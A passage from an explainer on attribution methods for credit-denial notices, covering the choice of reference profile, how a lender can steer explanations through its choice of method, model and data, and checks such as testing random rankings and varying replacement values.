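The setting is a clearer guide to which reference profile to use. Suppose the applicant uses 50% of their available credit, people who barely qualify use 45% on average, and the safest borrowers use 10%. Credit utilisation looks like a major reason for the denial if the reference is the safest borrowers, but a minor one if it is people who barely qualify.

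Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the cut-off. A notice explains why the lender denied the application, and applicants want to know where they fell short of approval, not of perfection. The first of the CFPB's two methods also uses people at or just above the passing score. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input. The rule permits a reference near the cut-off but does not require one, since the CFPB's second method compares the applicant with everyone who applied.

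### Who chooses the metric?

Regulation B lets the lender choose the method. The lender's interests oppose those of a rejected applicant, so it may prefer reasons that are hard to challenge. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish this situation from cooperative ones, such as a developer looking for faults in a model, where everyone wants the most informative explanation.

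Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom the bank has, even if it never falsifies anything:

- It can choose the explanation method. For the same person and the same income model, SHAP gave a large value to the first feature, while another method gave the largest to the ninth.
- It can choose the model. On a set of diabetes records, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even when the predictions matched.
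- It can choose the reference data. In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing a person with everyone instead of only their own group moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations are trivial or harmful when interests conflict. They advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, for example for discrimination. This is good advice for a regulator, who can then choose the test. It doesn't help applicants, who usually receive one notice and cannot query the model. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out what an examiner can establish from queries alone.

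They also say that no explanation of a complex model can be more correct than another, because no unique true reason exists. That is too strong once someone has specified what an explanation must claim. If a notice says that correcting the two named factors would lower the predicted risk more than correcting any other two, an examiner can check this by running the model. A regulator could therefore limit the bank's freedom by setting the claim, the reference profile and the selection rule in advance.

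The bank would still choose the model, so it could pick whichever of several equally accurate models had the most convenient explanations, or change how a model responds to unusual inputs without affecting real decisions. Hsia and colleagues used the second approach to raise comprehensiveness. A fixed metric would therefore have to be combined with direct tests of the model.

### Checks before relying on a ranking

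The first step is to write down the claim before calculating any score. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, ask researchers to define what they are explaining and to whom. For example, "Reducing this applicant's utilisation to the average of people who barely qualify would lower the predicted risk more than any other single correction" is specific enough to test, while "Utilisation is important" is too vague. The specific claim also specifies the comparison, the favourable response and the reference.

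Sarpong and Commey provide a ten-item checklist for reporting the remaining details. It includes which output the attribution explains, what counts as a feature, what replaces a missing feature, how much the results vary between runs and which failures are known for the setting. They also suggest an order for investigating two methods that disagree:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
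2. Compare their replacement values and what they mean by a missing feature.
3. Run each method with more samples to see how much of the difference is approximation error.
4. Report a real disagreement only if these steps do not explain it.

The ranking should then be checked with a test that was not used to build or select it. Even a closely related metric can expose a problem, as deletion area did when Zhang and McMillan's EQO scored poorly on it. A test that does not rely on masked inputs, such as a planted cue, is better still. For the credit notice, a simple test is to correct each factor in turn, including those the notice leaves out. In the example, this would reveal the two missing factors.

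Scoring random rankings tests whether the metric can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Comprehensiveness could not do this reliably in Huang and Chan's tests. With four factors, there are only six possible two-factor notices, so a lender can score them all. For longer inputs, a developer can score a large sample of random orders and see how many do as well as the chosen one. A stricter check is to measure the metric's diagnosticity. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this by editing the model to create pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful. A metric that passes is reliable for the kind of faithfulness in those pairs, which may not be the kind a particular decision needs.

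The last check is to change the replacement value and see whether the top features stay the same. Sarpong and Commey do not count a change as a fault unless the researcher hides the choice of value or presents the result as the only correct one. How much a change matters depends on the claim. A lender that has promised to compare applicants with people who barely qualify need not worry if comparing them with the safest borrowers gives a different list of features. But if two equally reasonable profiles of people who barely qualify give different lists, the lender should not present either as the only correct one.
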